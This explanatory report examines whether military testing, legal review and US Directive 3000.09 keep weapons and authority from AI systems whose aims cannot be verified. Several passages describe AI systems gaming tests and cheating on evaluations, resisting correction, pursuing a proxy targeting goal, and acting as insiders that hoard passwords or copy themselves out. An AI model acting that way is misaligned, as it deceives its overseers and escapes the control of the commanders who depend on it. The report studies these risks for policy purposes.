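# Is military caution a brake on handing power to unverified AI?

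## Why might armies be slow to trust AI, and why does it matter?

Military caution about artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the tests, rules and habits that armed forces use to decide how much a machine may do on its own. Services test weapons before fielding them, lawyers check whether troops could use them lawfully, commanders restrict what a machine may do without a person's consent, and engineers assume that an enemy will try to jam or deceive it. Most of these practices are older than modern AI, and their designers did not have in mind the risk that an AI may be misaligned, meaning that it competently pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The practices now bear on that risk because a misaligned AI can do little harm without power, and armed forces could give it weapons, networks and authority.

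Suppose a contractor offers a corps commander an AI system that finds and ranks targets. In exercises it has found more of the opposing force than her staff did, much faster and with fewer mistakes. Nobody can verify its aims. The contractor can describe how engineers trained it and show its results, but cannot say whether it learned to look for the targets that matter or for something that coincided with them in training. The commander could refuse the system, use it as an adviser and have an officer check each recommendation, or connect it to drones and artillery and let it act. Whether military caution would keep a misaligned AI from power depends on what she and her superiors choose, and on whether they would choose the same in the second month of a war that was going badly.

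AI systems are hard to verify because of how engineers build them. In conventional software, engineers can trace explicit rules and check that the program will behave as intended, according to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security. A neural network learns its behaviour from data and stores it in as many as trillions of numerical parameters, which nobody can read as instructions. According to *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), people who use an opaque system may have little reason to trust it, because it always remains partly unpredictable to them. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, treats acquiring military AI and building troops' trust in it as separate problems.

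An officer's scepticism mattered in 1983, when a Soviet warning system showed five incoming American nuclear missiles and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov correctly judged the alarm false. Luisa Rodriguez retells the episode when introducing an interview with Paul Scharre, an analyst of autonomous weapons, who worries that nobody knows how to control escalation, or end a war, once the fighting runs faster than people can follow. In a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of AI leadership. The survey measures expert opinion rather than the risk itself, and it had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

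### Autonomy, testing and review

Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon is pushing to build AI into its weapons while no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. US policy classifies weapons by the human's role, not the machine's sophistication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected, such as a missile that steers itself towards a target someone picked. Officers describe this arrangement as having a human "in the loop". An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The human is "on the loop" if an operator watches the system and can halt an engagement, and "out of the loop" otherwise.

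Under these definitions, a machine's capability does not determine whether it is an autonomous weapon. If the commander's target-finder only advises, it is a decision-support system, however capable it is. Such a system is software that gathers information or recommends actions but does not itself release a weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe how one might work. Analysts ask it for targets in their area. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and civilians' social media posts, and returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian damage for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead, and the system displays a warning that their munition has a larger blast radius. The commander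 and a military lawyer then weigh the risk of the target escaping against the added risk to civilians. People make every formal decision, but the software has already shaped the options they consider.

Before a weapon reaches troops, it normally goes through two sorts of test. Developmental testing checks during design whether a system meets its specification. For a target-finder, testers might count how often it tells a tank from a lorry in a fixed set of images. In operational testing, typical users work with the system in realistic conditions to establish whether it works in combat. A tired staff might use the target-finder against an opposing force that has put out decoys. Certification is the formal finding by a responsible authority that a system meets a set standard and may enter use. It normally applies only to the version that was tested, so software that keeps learning is hard to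 certify.

Lawyers conduct a separate review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances", as quoted by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. According to the ICRC's undated overview, *Review of new weapons*, only a few countries are known to have formal review procedures. Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the things to be reviewed now include software that can attack an adversary's networks by itself.

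Testers, certifiers and lawyers look mainly at what a system does, so they see its aims only as far as those aims show in its behaviour.

### Malfunction, manipulation and misalignment

An AI that malfunctions fails at the task its users gave it. In 1991 a software timing error caused a Patriot air-defence battery to miss an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. According to CNAS, incidents like this prompted decades of investment in testing, which has worked reasonably well for conventional software.

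Armies may be slow to trust AI because enemies can interfere with it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that autonomous drones US start-ups sent to Ukraine proved error-prone, hard to repair and easy to foil with fairly basic jamming, and that Ukraine relied on them only to a limited extent. Jamming only blocks a machine's signals, but spoofing feeds it false ones, so that it misreads its position or surroundings. An enemy can also poison the data a model learns from, long before the model reaches a battlefield.

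In military terms, alignment is the degree to which a system's objectives and behaviour match commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement. A system can be misaligned without malfunctioning or being attacked. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine overseers who fine-tune a targeting system and unwittingly reward it for choosing targets that are easy to confirm, so it learns to put these ahead of more valuable ones. Every target on its list might be genuine and its accuracy score excellent, while the enemy's headquarters stays near the bottom. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) ranks alignment as arguably the most important test of readiness, since a misaligned AI can become "an active liability".

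These failures call for different remedies. A better model usually malfunctions less, but CNAS warns that a more capable model with the wrong objective may only get better at pursuing it, and may resist correction, which a merely unreliable model would not do. Manipulation and misalignment have more in common, since a model that an enemy has compromised can behave much like a misaligned one, and many of the same tools help to detect both. Official thinking developed around the older dangers. When the Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, it listed causes of failure including human error, malfunctions, coding errors, cyber attacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The list was explicitly open-ended, but it did not name a system that competently pursues the wrong objective.

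Experts disagree about how much weight misalignment deserves. A July article from CNAS (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found cheating in at least one in six of frontier models' successful completions of its hardest tasks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested cheated or tried to. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cautions that many of the more alarming findings, of blackmail or sabotage, come from staged experiments. *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), calls some safety claims about military AI overblown for similar reasons. Cheating on a test is quite different from working against a commander, but it does show that capable models can acquire aims nobody wanted, which is enough to make the commander's problem real.

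### What a military could hand over

Governments guard weapon release, the power to fire, more openly than any other power they could give AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites this agreement as an example of rivals' shared interest in avoiding accidental war.

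Target nomination is the power to propose what to fire at. A person still approves each strike, but the software draws up the list of targets, and the person may have no time to check it. For this reason, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats the software that combines sensor feeds, picks targets and directs drones as a weapon system in its own right. Directive 3000.09, the current US policy on autonomous weapons, covers only weapon systems.

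An AI could control networks and software without having any weapon. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that agencies should treat AI models with authorised access to classified networks as potential insider threats. According to CNAS, such a model might, for example, store passwords for later or copy itself to an outside system. The Pentagon has shown some caution here too. An instruction that took effect in September 2026 classes AI-generated code as unverified input and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

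Planning and command include drafting operations, assigning forces and, at the extreme, giving orders. The official US position has been that AI advises and people decide whether to use force. War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, quotes Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, as saying in 2023 that there is "always a human responsible for the use of force". Responsibility requires less than control, since a commander can answer for a plan she had no time to examine. An army could have strict rules for releasing weapons but still be careless about how it uses AI in the steps leading up to that decision.

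### The brake view and the erosion view

Armed forces can be expected to be cautious about AI for ordinary reasons. Their mistakes kill people, often on their own side. In a hierarchy, whoever delegates a task keeps the blame if it goes wrong. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports the Pentagon's position that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use. Equipment also stays in service for decades, and CSIS complains that American integration work goes overwhelmingly into connecting legacy systems to each other. Wars are rare, so a peacetime force gets little evidence about what works. CFR doubts that enough data yet exists for a defensive network larger than Israel's Iron Dome to operate autonomously with a high degree of trust.

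The brake view, that military caution keeps power from unverified AI, builds on this conservatism. As an argument it needs four premises:

1. Commanders and officials withhold authority from an AI until they have good evidence that it does what they intend.
2. A misaligned AI usually cannot supply that evidence, either because tests expose it or because nobody can verify so opaque a system.
3. The demand for evidence covers every power through which an AI could do serious harm, and not only the firing of weapons.
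4. The demand survives war, rivalry and political pressure.

The second premise allows for two different brakes. Armies might refuse any AI they cannot verify, which would work even if they had no skill at detecting bad aims. Or they might accept any AI that passes their tests, in which case the brake works only if the tests can detect bad aims.

History supports the brake view less than it seems to. According to *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), the AI revolution has been "just over the horizon" for nearly a century, because the uncertainty of war hinders ambitious automation and because commercial AI depends on institutional conditions that war may not provide. Ukraine's limited use of the start-ups' drones fits that account. But in such cases soldiers held back from machines that worked badly. CNAS expects lack of trust to replace lack of capability as the main limit on adoption.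 Past restraint is weak evidence of how armies will treat a system that works very well but that nobody can verify.

The erosion view is that caution gives way under pressure. Its premises are these:

1. An AI becomes more useful as its users give it more access and authority.
2. Leaders believe that rivals will take this advantage, and so count delay as a danger in itself.
3. The same leaders can shorten, waive or redefine the checks.
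4. Good performance then stands in for verified aims, and a misaligned AI can perform well.

CNAS supports the opening premise by reasoning that a good intelligence analyst is more useful with wider access to data, and a good planner with a connection to command systems. There is plenty of evidence on rivalry. The Pentagon accepts in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CSIS argues that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learns from every engagement, and writes that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Hill and Gerras (2024), writing for the Army War College, consider the rise of "empowered military AI" inevitable and want arms control to prepare for it.

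The claim that leaders can loosen the checks is harder to assess, because a faster check is not always a weaker one. A Pentagon memo of September 2026 calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons to be done within ten days and directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also forbids repeat safety reviews, but only where no material change has created a new risk, which seems more like avoiding duplicate work than being reckless. The more serious charge, made in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), is that AI developers have replaced established safety methods and terms with vague substitutes, and so lowered the thresholds that defence systems used to meet. Doctrine also shows signs of shifting. Targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 foresees systems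 in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, though officials replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

The Pentagon's Project Agincourt, an effort to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, will use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This is a sound way to weed out machines that do not work, but the commander's target-finder would pass because its results are its strongest point.

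Few analysts fully accept either view. In a March commentary on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, CNAS (2026) argued that the United States must both adopt AI faster and keep it under human control. But the corps commander would act differently under each view. If the brake view is right, she keeps an officer checking each recommendation until someone can verify the system's aims, even when checking makes her miss targets. If the erosion view is right, she drops the check once that officer becomes the slowest part of the process.

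## What does the US rule on autonomous weapons require?

In the US armed forces, the corps commander could not simply connect her AI to armed drones and let it choose its targets. Directive 3000.09 sets out what developers must build into such a weapon, how testers must examine it and which officials must approve it. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks approved the current version in January 2023. The Federation of American Scientists quoted its original aim as limiting failures "that could lead to unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack.

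The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service corrects news reports on this point, and Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Even Tan writes that, on a natural reading, the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. The directive requires approval for such weapons, so officials could authorise one without changing the policy.

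### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers armed systems from design to use, whether or not they are lethal. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and anything that is not a weapon system. The directive therefore does not cover the commander's target-finder as long as the software only advises.

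A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to an operator and choose the moment to fire, as long as the operator selects what it engages. The operator may select an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a group. An officer who sends missiles against six tanks that a scout has seen in a valley is using semi-autonomous weapons. If she sends the missiles to destroy any tank of that model they come across, they are autonomous weapons.

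Tan complains that the Pentagon has not made clear how narrowly a target group must be defined. The directive's glossary partly clarifies this by ruling out general classes and types of target, but it does not resolve Tan's harder case. In that case, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for individual tanks, software is deciding which vehicles belonged to the group. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be held accountable for an unlawful strike.

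The directive also defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do alone, but a semi-autonomous weapon by what it "is intended to" do. Anduril, a US defence company, makes Altius drones that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but according to Tan, its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator made the final decision on each engagement. The directive covers some of these cases by requiring the same approval for a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as for an autonomous one. But a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if none of its modes is *intended* to work autonomously, which seems to let a manufacturer build in the ability and a military service declare that it will not use it. Tan would keep the present definitions and clarify them. CSIS counts targeting software as a weapon system and wants a new definition that includes it.

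### Human judgment and testing

Every weapon must be designed to let its users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls it a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Human judgment in this sense does not require manual control. A commander exercises it when she decides that a munition may attack radars it finds along a stretch of coast for the next hour, even if she never sees what it hits.

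The standard is flexible for a good reason. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and they could lose the ship if a person had to approve every shot. But the standard also does not rule out any arrangement in advance, so whether it restrains anyone depends on the officials who apply it.

Other requirements are more exact. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The Department of Defense also requires "appropriate" technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. Read strictly, this would exclude most large neural networks, since nobody can fully explain how they work, but in practice officials can decide how much explanation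 is enough.

Weapons must undergo developmental and operational tests in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", probe the weapon's cyber defences and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data. After the first round of operational testing, any further change to the system requires tests to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. If a change creates a new operating state, testers must examine how the weapon behaves in that state. If it alters how the system can move between states, they may have to test the whole weapon again. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the test office) directs this work.

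The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of a change that would require a weapon to be tested again. If a munition learned from combat data to recognise a new kind of launcher, its old test results would no longer be enough. This is probably the most demanding part of the directive for AI, because a model that kept learning in the field would need to be retested repeatedly.

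The goal of all this is "sufficient confidence", not certainty. In the glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not "never engaging targets". This standard is sensible for a weapon that sometimes misses, but it fits misalignment less well. Suppose the imagined targeting system from earlier, which learned to prefer targets that are easy to confirm, controlled weapons. Every target it struck might be one that the commander was willing to attack, so it would cause no unintended engagements even though it was pursuing the wrong objective.

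### Senior review and its exceptions

Some autonomous weapons need an approval called senior review on top of the ordinary tests and legal checks. The review has two stages, and three officials must approve the weapon at each. The table lists what the Department of Defense requires them to verify.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must approve** | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
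| **Human judgment** | The design allows for it | Demonstrations of the weapon, its training and its doctrine have shown that it works |
| **Safety** | The design limits time and area, accounts for risks to non-targets and minimises failures | Safeguards against accidents, tampering and cyber attack are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| **Testing** | Plans exist for realistic tests | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
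| **Law** | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Formal development begins roughly when a project moves from proving its technology to being a programme to build a weapon. Horowitz stressed in 2023 that the policy does not cover earlier laboratory work and field experiments.

Four kinds of weapon escape senior review, though not testing or legal review:

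- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their users intend them to act autonomously;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they select only equipment, not people, as targets;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
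- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming.

The exemption for bases and crewed platforms fits existing air defences such as the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which can fire automatically when missiles arrive too fast for a person to choose among them. Scharre pointed out to Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision extended the exemption to networked defences, so the supervisor need not be where the weapon is. This helps a force that spreads out its launchers, but leaves no one at the weapon if the link fails and it fires in error.

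The exemption for uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023, and it may be the easiest to interpret too broadly. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, observed that almost any weapon on a drone over enemy territory could count as "defending" the drone. On his reading, the Army could give a supply-carrying robot dog an autonomous cannon without senior approval, so long as the robot did not target humans. It could still target enemy tanks, which are equipment but usually have people inside.

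If a weapon needs review, the service that wants it must submit it. Pentagon acquisition rules must require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. A working group from across the Pentagon can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks. The organisation that wants a weapon therefore has a large say in whether anyone outside it must approve the weapon.

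The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the review's two stages may request a waiver. The directive neither defines urgent need nor limits how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers only the senior review, and other parts of the directive still require the weapon to be tested and its legality reviewed. The Pentagon does lose a judgment from officials outside the service on whether the design and the tests were good enough.

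### A loitering munition in the approval process

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. It is to destroy mobile rocket launchers behind enemy lines, where jamming will cut its link to the operator. The directive contains a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. Under the rules it illustrates, the Army would have to work through these questions:

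1. **Does the directive cover it?** It does, because the munition is armed and guides itself.
2. **Who selects the target?** If an operator picks out a launcher on a screen before the link drops, the munition is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The Army prefers a version in which the operator draws a box on a map and the munition attacks any launcher of a given model inside it. A model of launcher is not a specific target group, so this version is autonomous.
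3. **Is it exempt?** It carries explosives, it hunts launchers instead of defending a base or vehicle, and nobody can supervise it once the link is gone. No exemption applies.
4. **Does an earlier approval cover it?** The Army already has a semi-autonomous version, but turning that into an autonomous weapon requires a fresh review.
5. **Will officials let development begin?** The three officials check, among other things, that the design keeps the munition inside its box, that it allows for the risk to civilian lorries, and that the test plan includes decoys and jamming.
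6. **Will officials let troops have it?** After the tests, a slightly different trio decides whether the results and the training are good enough.

Changing an approved weapon can require new approval. If the Army later wanted the munition to attack fuel trucks as well, or retrained its recognition software for another region, it would have to decide whether the new version differed "substantially" from the old. If it did, the Army would need both approvals again.

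A programme manager who works through these questions has an obvious reason to choose the version in which an operator picks the launcher. That version avoids both reviews and keeps a person's decision in the process, but it makes the munition less useful wherever jamming is heavy.

### Has the directive ever stopped a weapon?

There is no public record of officials refusing a weapon under senior review. In March 2019, more than six years after Carter issued the policy, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that after the 2023 revision, the Pentagon repeatedly declined, over months of enquiries, to discuss the review of any particular weapon. One senior official did say at a conference that August that the process had started, but that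 it was "not unclassified".

One possible explanation is that managers keep an operator in the process to avoid senior review, as with the loitering munition. Anduril's reported practice with the Altius fits this, but Tan notes that limits on autonomy often reflect remaining technical weaknesses, and buyers may want a person in charge anyway. Scharre's account of the 2012 version offers some further support. He told Breaking Defense that it did not explain how to carry out a review, and that it was not clear whom a programme should approach. This confusion may well have been part of what put managers off, and the 2023 revision set out to remove it. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the new version was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light".

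The directive may instead have been irrelevant. It exempted the automatic air defences the United States already had, and it did not apply to experiments. Even in 2023 the most advanced autonomous programmes, such as the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft, were still experimental. On this account, no weapon underwent senior review because none had reached the stage that required it. Breaking Defense raised a more worrying possibility, that weapons had reached that stage but received waivers, which would also make the review irrelevant.

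Secrecy cannot easily explain the 2019 statement, which was a plain denial. It explains the later silence much better, especially given the official's remark that the process had begun. Secret reviews may be rigorous, and the Pentagon has reasons not to tell an enemy which weapons can act alone. But outsiders cannot tell whether a secret review is strict or a formality.

The most likely explanation seems to be that no weapon needed the review up to 2019, and that any reviews since 2023 have been kept secret. The rule may also have deterred people from proposing weapons throughout, but there is little public evidence of this, since a weapon that nobody proposed leaves little trace. This record is weak support for the view that military caution acts as a brake. The review was never used in its first six years, so its history shows almost nothing about how officials would treat a highly capable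 weapon whose aims they could not verify.

### Reporting to Congress

Congress has not limited what the Pentagon may approve, but it has required the Pentagon to disclose more. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain the reasons. The act for fiscal 2025 also requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

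The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing any waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex.

The duty to report waivers to Congress makes it harder to issue one quietly, but it does not let Congress block one. The Pentagon may issue a waiver first and report it a month later, when troops could already be using the weapon. If a service decides its weapon is exempt, it needs no waiver and does not have to notify Congress. The duty also applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot escape it just by reissuing the policy. But if a new version dropped senior review, there would be no waivers to report.

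### NSPM-11 and the missing update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. The Pentagon already had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, as Horowitz explained in 2023, so the memorandum shortens an existing cycle, although CSIS describes it as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Yearly reviews would let officials respond to new evidence about AI, and would also give them more opportunities to relax the rules.

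The memorandum replaces President Biden's policy on AI in national security and rests on four principles, which it calls pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
- **Adaptation:** they should draw on commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers.
- **Assurance:** they must make sure that the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must test it.
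- **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use.

The new directive must be consistent with all four, and the memorandum does not settle which takes priority when they conflict. An official could cite adoption to justify dropping a review, or assurance to justify keeping it.

Two of the definitions are directly relevant to misalignment. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it. Steerability is closer to alignment than anything in the 2012 list of failures. But agencies must assure only that systems are *designed* to be steerable, and nobody yet has a dependable way to verify a large model's objectives. The memorandum required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for testing AI within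 120 days, and it required agencies to prioritize research on steerability and controllability.

It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Nguyen and Horowitz connect this provision to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The ban on outside control protects troops from a supplier switching off a weapon in mid-battle, but it also means that a supplier who discovered a dangerous flaw would have to persuade the government before acting on it.

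Readers of the memorandum disagree about where it leads. Horowitz finds more continuity than change in it and considers an update to the directive sensible and already expected, though he adds that everything depends on what the update contains. The privacy group EPIC takes a darker view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps combat veteran, objected to the speed. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked whether anyone had properly analysed how changes might endanger American troops, and warned that adversaries might manipulate "hastily fielded systems" into causing incidents that lead the United States to lose access to foreign bases. He is using two ordinary military fears, friendly fire and enemy tampering, to argue for keeping the checks. He asked for answers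 by 26 June, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. In early December the 2023 version of the directive was still the latest one publicly available. The Pentagon may have written a new version without publishing it. It revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, as NDTV reported, and a revised directive could likewise reach the defence committees before the public sees it. Nguyen wants Congress to write the new rules into law once they exist, but in mid-November committee staff were still negotiating the defence bill for fiscal 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

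Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building the organisation that would use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines for setting up a new command to bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. The Pentagon plans to choose the command's first permanent commander by 7 January 2027 and to have it in initial operation by 1 October. Vincent does not mention a new directive when describing the deadlines.

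## How are weapons tested, and why is learning software hard to test?

Directive 3000.09 calls for testing that gives "sufficient confidence" in an autonomous weapon, and the US armed forces have decades of practice at establishing it for guns, missiles and aircraft. Their methods work best when engineers have written down what a weapon should do and testers can stage most of the situations it will meet. For software that learns from data, often neither condition holds. Testers can still learn a lot about such software, but their results justify less confidence than a commander might suppose.

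### From requirement to fielding

Suppose the Army goes ahead with the loitering munition that hunts rocket launchers inside a box on a map. The Army first sets requirements, perhaps that the munition must find nine out of ten launchers and never leave the box. The programme's managers then write a master test plan, which sets the thresholds the munition must meet and the points at which officials decide whether to continue. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study of how the Air Force tests AI, describes the traditional sequence of tests that follows.

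Developmental tests come first. The contractor and government engineers check whether the seeker picks out launchers in recorded images and whether the airframe survives the cold. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees this stage. If the munition fails, the engineers have to change the design.

In operational tests, typical soldiers launch the munition at crews who hide, move and put out decoys. The service's own test organisation, rather than the test office, usually runs these trials. A weapon that fails goes back to developmental testing. The test office approves every major programme's operational test plans and judges whether the tests were adequate, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

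In live-fire tests, the government fires at vehicles and aircraft to see whether their crews would survive, and fires munitions at realistic targets to see whether they destroy them. According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, which campaigns against weakening the test office, Congress created the office in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed embarrassingly in tests. Congress added live-fire testing in 1986, after unrealistic tests of the Bradley fighting vehicle.

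A failing report has limited power to stop production. The Army may build a first small batch of munitions, known as low-rate initial production, before the tests end. Under the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, a major programme may not go beyond that batch until it has completed initial operational testing, but the law does not require it to pass. The U.S. Code sets a similar condition for live-fire tests of major munitions, and also requires the report to be submitted.

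Bad results can therefore delay a weapon and embarrass its backers, but officials who may want it badly still decide whether to buy it. The embarrassment has some effect, because the test office's reports give legislators an account to compare with a service's own account of its programme. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that Congress regards the office as "an honest broker".

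The services have also found ways to buy weapons before test results are in. GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1994) criticized them for using low-rate production to buy weapons prematurely. Today, a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition skips some traditional steps. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that independent oversight may not keep pace with it, particularly now that the Pentagon has cut the test office's staff.

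GAO regards testing as the "canary in the coal mine". On its account, programmes start from optimistic assumptions that tests later expose, so less testing would let defects reach the troops. Impatience with testing is still understandable. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, and programme managers often blame delays on problems that tests uncover.

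### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the munition goes through a series of trials without a single failure. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero. Let p be the chance that it fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find how bad the munition could plausibly be, statisticians look for the value of p that would leave only a 5% chance of such a clean run:

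(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n launches without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty clean launches therefore show only that the munition probably fails less than one time in ten. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the Army would need about 30,000 clean launches, or about 47,000 launches if one failed. If each munition cost $100,000, the 30,000 launches would use up $3 billion in munitions.

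This arithmetic makes tests much better at measuring ordinary performance than at ruling out rare disasters. A few dozen launches will show whether the munition usually finds its target launcher, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it would strike a school bus once in 10,000 flights. The rule also assumes that the munition stays the same throughout and that the trials resemble its future use. If either assumption fails, even 30,000 launches without such a strike may not support the bound.

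Testers can save trials by varying several conditions at once, which engineers call combinatorial testing. Ten conditions that may each be present or absent, such as rain, darkness, jamming and decoys, can combine in 1,024 ways, but six well-chosen trials cover every combination of any two conditions. The method assumes that most failures come from one condition or two acting together, and that testers have thought of the ten that matter. It can find failures but doesn't measure how often they happen. Six trials without a failure would still leave an upper bound of about 39% on the failure rate.

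Simulation saves more, because a computer can run thousands of engagements overnight. Engineers can also use it to search for failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward, to look for the most likely ways that a new aircraft collision-avoidance system could let two planes come dangerously close. It examined prototypes during development, when engineers could still fix the problems it found.

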